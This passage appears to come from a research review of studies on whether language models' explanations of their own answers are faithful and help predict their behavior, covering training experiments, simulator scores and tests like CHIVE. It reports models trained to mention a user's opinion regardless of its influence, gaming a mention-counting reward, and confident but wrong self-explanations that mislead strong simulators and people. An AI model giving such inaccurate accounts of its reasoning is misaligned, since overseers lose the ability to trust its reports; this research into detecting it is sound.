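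Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions each. Both models became much better at predicting how edits affect new behaviors, including behaviors from a separate set of conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. The training also helped with planted hints, even though it hadn't included any. By contrast, Hase and Potts saw no transfer between hints and general changes.

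Training on the written explanations worked less well. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B attributed its answer to an opinion the user had stated. Each of the two kinds of training produced a separate version of the model.

| Task for Qwen3-8B | When the opinion had changed the answer | When it hadn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no, before training | 100% | 100% |
| Answer yes or no, after training | 82% | 9% |
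| Write an explanation, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Write an explanation, after training | 84% | 82% |

After training on explanations, the model mentioned the user's opinion in most cases where it mattered, but almost as often where it didn't. A reward that only counted mentions would score this highly. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% of cases where it mattered and 31% where it didn't.

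For the unplanned behaviors, the researchers gave the explanations to five simulators of different strengths. The trained models' explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, which already predicted well from the conversation alone. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models confidently described which specific edits would change their behavior, but were often wrong.

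One likely reason the yes-or-no training worked better is that the question names the possible cause, whereas a model writing an explanation has to pick it out of everything in a long prompt. Judges have a similar advantage when a rubric names the missing step. Data quality may also matter, since the yes-or-no labels had been checked by experiment but not every claim in the written explanations had.

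The trained models don't seem to have relied on special access to their own workings. Another model trained on the same questions about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior just as well as Qwen3-8B did. So a developer could train a separate reward model to check whether an explanation names causes that matter. Running the edits is more reliable when it's possible, but a trained predictor could take less compute for the many texts that a policy writes.

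Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools that read a model's internal activations, including the natural language autoencoders that describe activations in words. None improved the predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

### Do ordinary explanations help anyone predict a model?

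The untrained models' explanations didn't help Karvonen and colleagues' simulators at all, but other studies have found clear benefits. The most positive is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models from five families. The models made yes-or-no decisions from short lists of facts, such as whether a patient with a certain age, blood pressure and type of chest pain has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the decision for a similar case that differed in one or two facts. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ is their accuracy with it, the score is

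$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 79%, for instance, scores 30%. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle is a respectable argument, but the explanation left out the gender of the people at risk, which changed the decision.

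Hong and Roth ran two studies of the same question in 2026. The first, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used questions from StrategyQA and included people as well as models. The second, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used questions about Wikipedia passages and compared short explanations written after the answer with step-by-step reasoning written before it. The table shows how much explanations raised prediction accuracy.

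| Study | Who made the predictions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues, lists of facts | Models | 4 to 11 |
| Hong and Roth, StrategyQA | A weaker model | About 31 |
| Hong and Roth, StrategyQA | A stronger model | About 15 |
| Hong and Roth, StrategyQA | 28 people | 2 |
| Hong and Roth, passages, explanation after the answer | A model | 3 to 4 |
| Hong and Roth, passages, step-by-step reasoning | A model | 18 to 24 |
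| Karvonen and colleagues, unexpected behavior | Models | None |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In Mayne and colleagues' study, each case had only a few facts, so an explanation that discussed the main ones covered much of what could change. Karvonen and colleagues' prompts were often long and messy, and the behavior was surprising by design. Even within Mayne and colleagues' study, the average score ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

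The gains also depend on what the reader already knows. A reader can learn enough about the subject from an explanation to predict the model's answers better, even if the explanation contains nothing about the model's decision. In the passage study, step-by-step reasoning from Llama raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by 18 points in predicting other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that wasn't specific to Llama.

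Mayne and colleagues found something similar when they replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell by only 2 to 4 points. The drop was consistent across all five model families, which suggests that explanations do contain some information specific to the model, but it is a small part of what they contain. A strong predictor may already have the rest, which would help explain why Karvonen and colleagues saw no benefit.

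The most worrying result for a reward model comes from the human participants. With explanations, they made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of five. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can distract people from what determines the model's answer.

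The comparison with the model judges isn't quite fair, because the judges could make no prediction when they couldn't infer an answer, while people always had to guess. Some of the judges' gain may come from attempting more predictions.

### Causes that nobody tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because both answers and explanations can vary between runs. If an answer changes by chance after an edit, a reward based on one run would teach the model to report a cause that doesn't exist. CHIVE reduces this problem by sampling many responses before and after each edit. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions for two models to estimate how much random variation affected the scores. For Qwen3-32B, it would limit a perfect predictor to 78%. The actual score was 36%, so most of the shortfall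 had other causes.

A more basic limit is that the test doesn't show whether an explanation reported every cause. Predicting the effects of the tested changes shows only that the explanation reported the causes behind those effects. Suppose a model answers "no" to the taxi question partly because of the user's opinion and partly because odd-sounding questions usually have that answer. If the test only removes the opinion, an explanation that mentions the opinion can get full marks without mentioning the wording.

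Testing each cause separately may not be enough either. If each is sufficient on its own, removing either one leaves the answer at "no". Cheah and colleagues' reward would treat both as irrelevant and penalize an explanation for mentioning them. A developer would have to remove them together to see that they mattered, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of possible causes.

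Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a different objection to tests based on hints. They argue that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because any short explanation must omit something. When they sampled many chains of thought for the same question, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning a hint about a professor's opinion at least once in 16 attempts. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in the formatting or metadata. Some omissions thus seem to depend on which chain of thought is sampled, while others are more persistent.

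Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers could train models to mention hints instead of reflecting what drives their decisions. Varied tests like CHIVE's make that less likely, but they still depend on someone thinking of the right edit. CHIVE's investigator traced the choice of *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's place on the list by moving it. A reward based only on other edits could have given the highest score to an explanation that cited the show's popularity.
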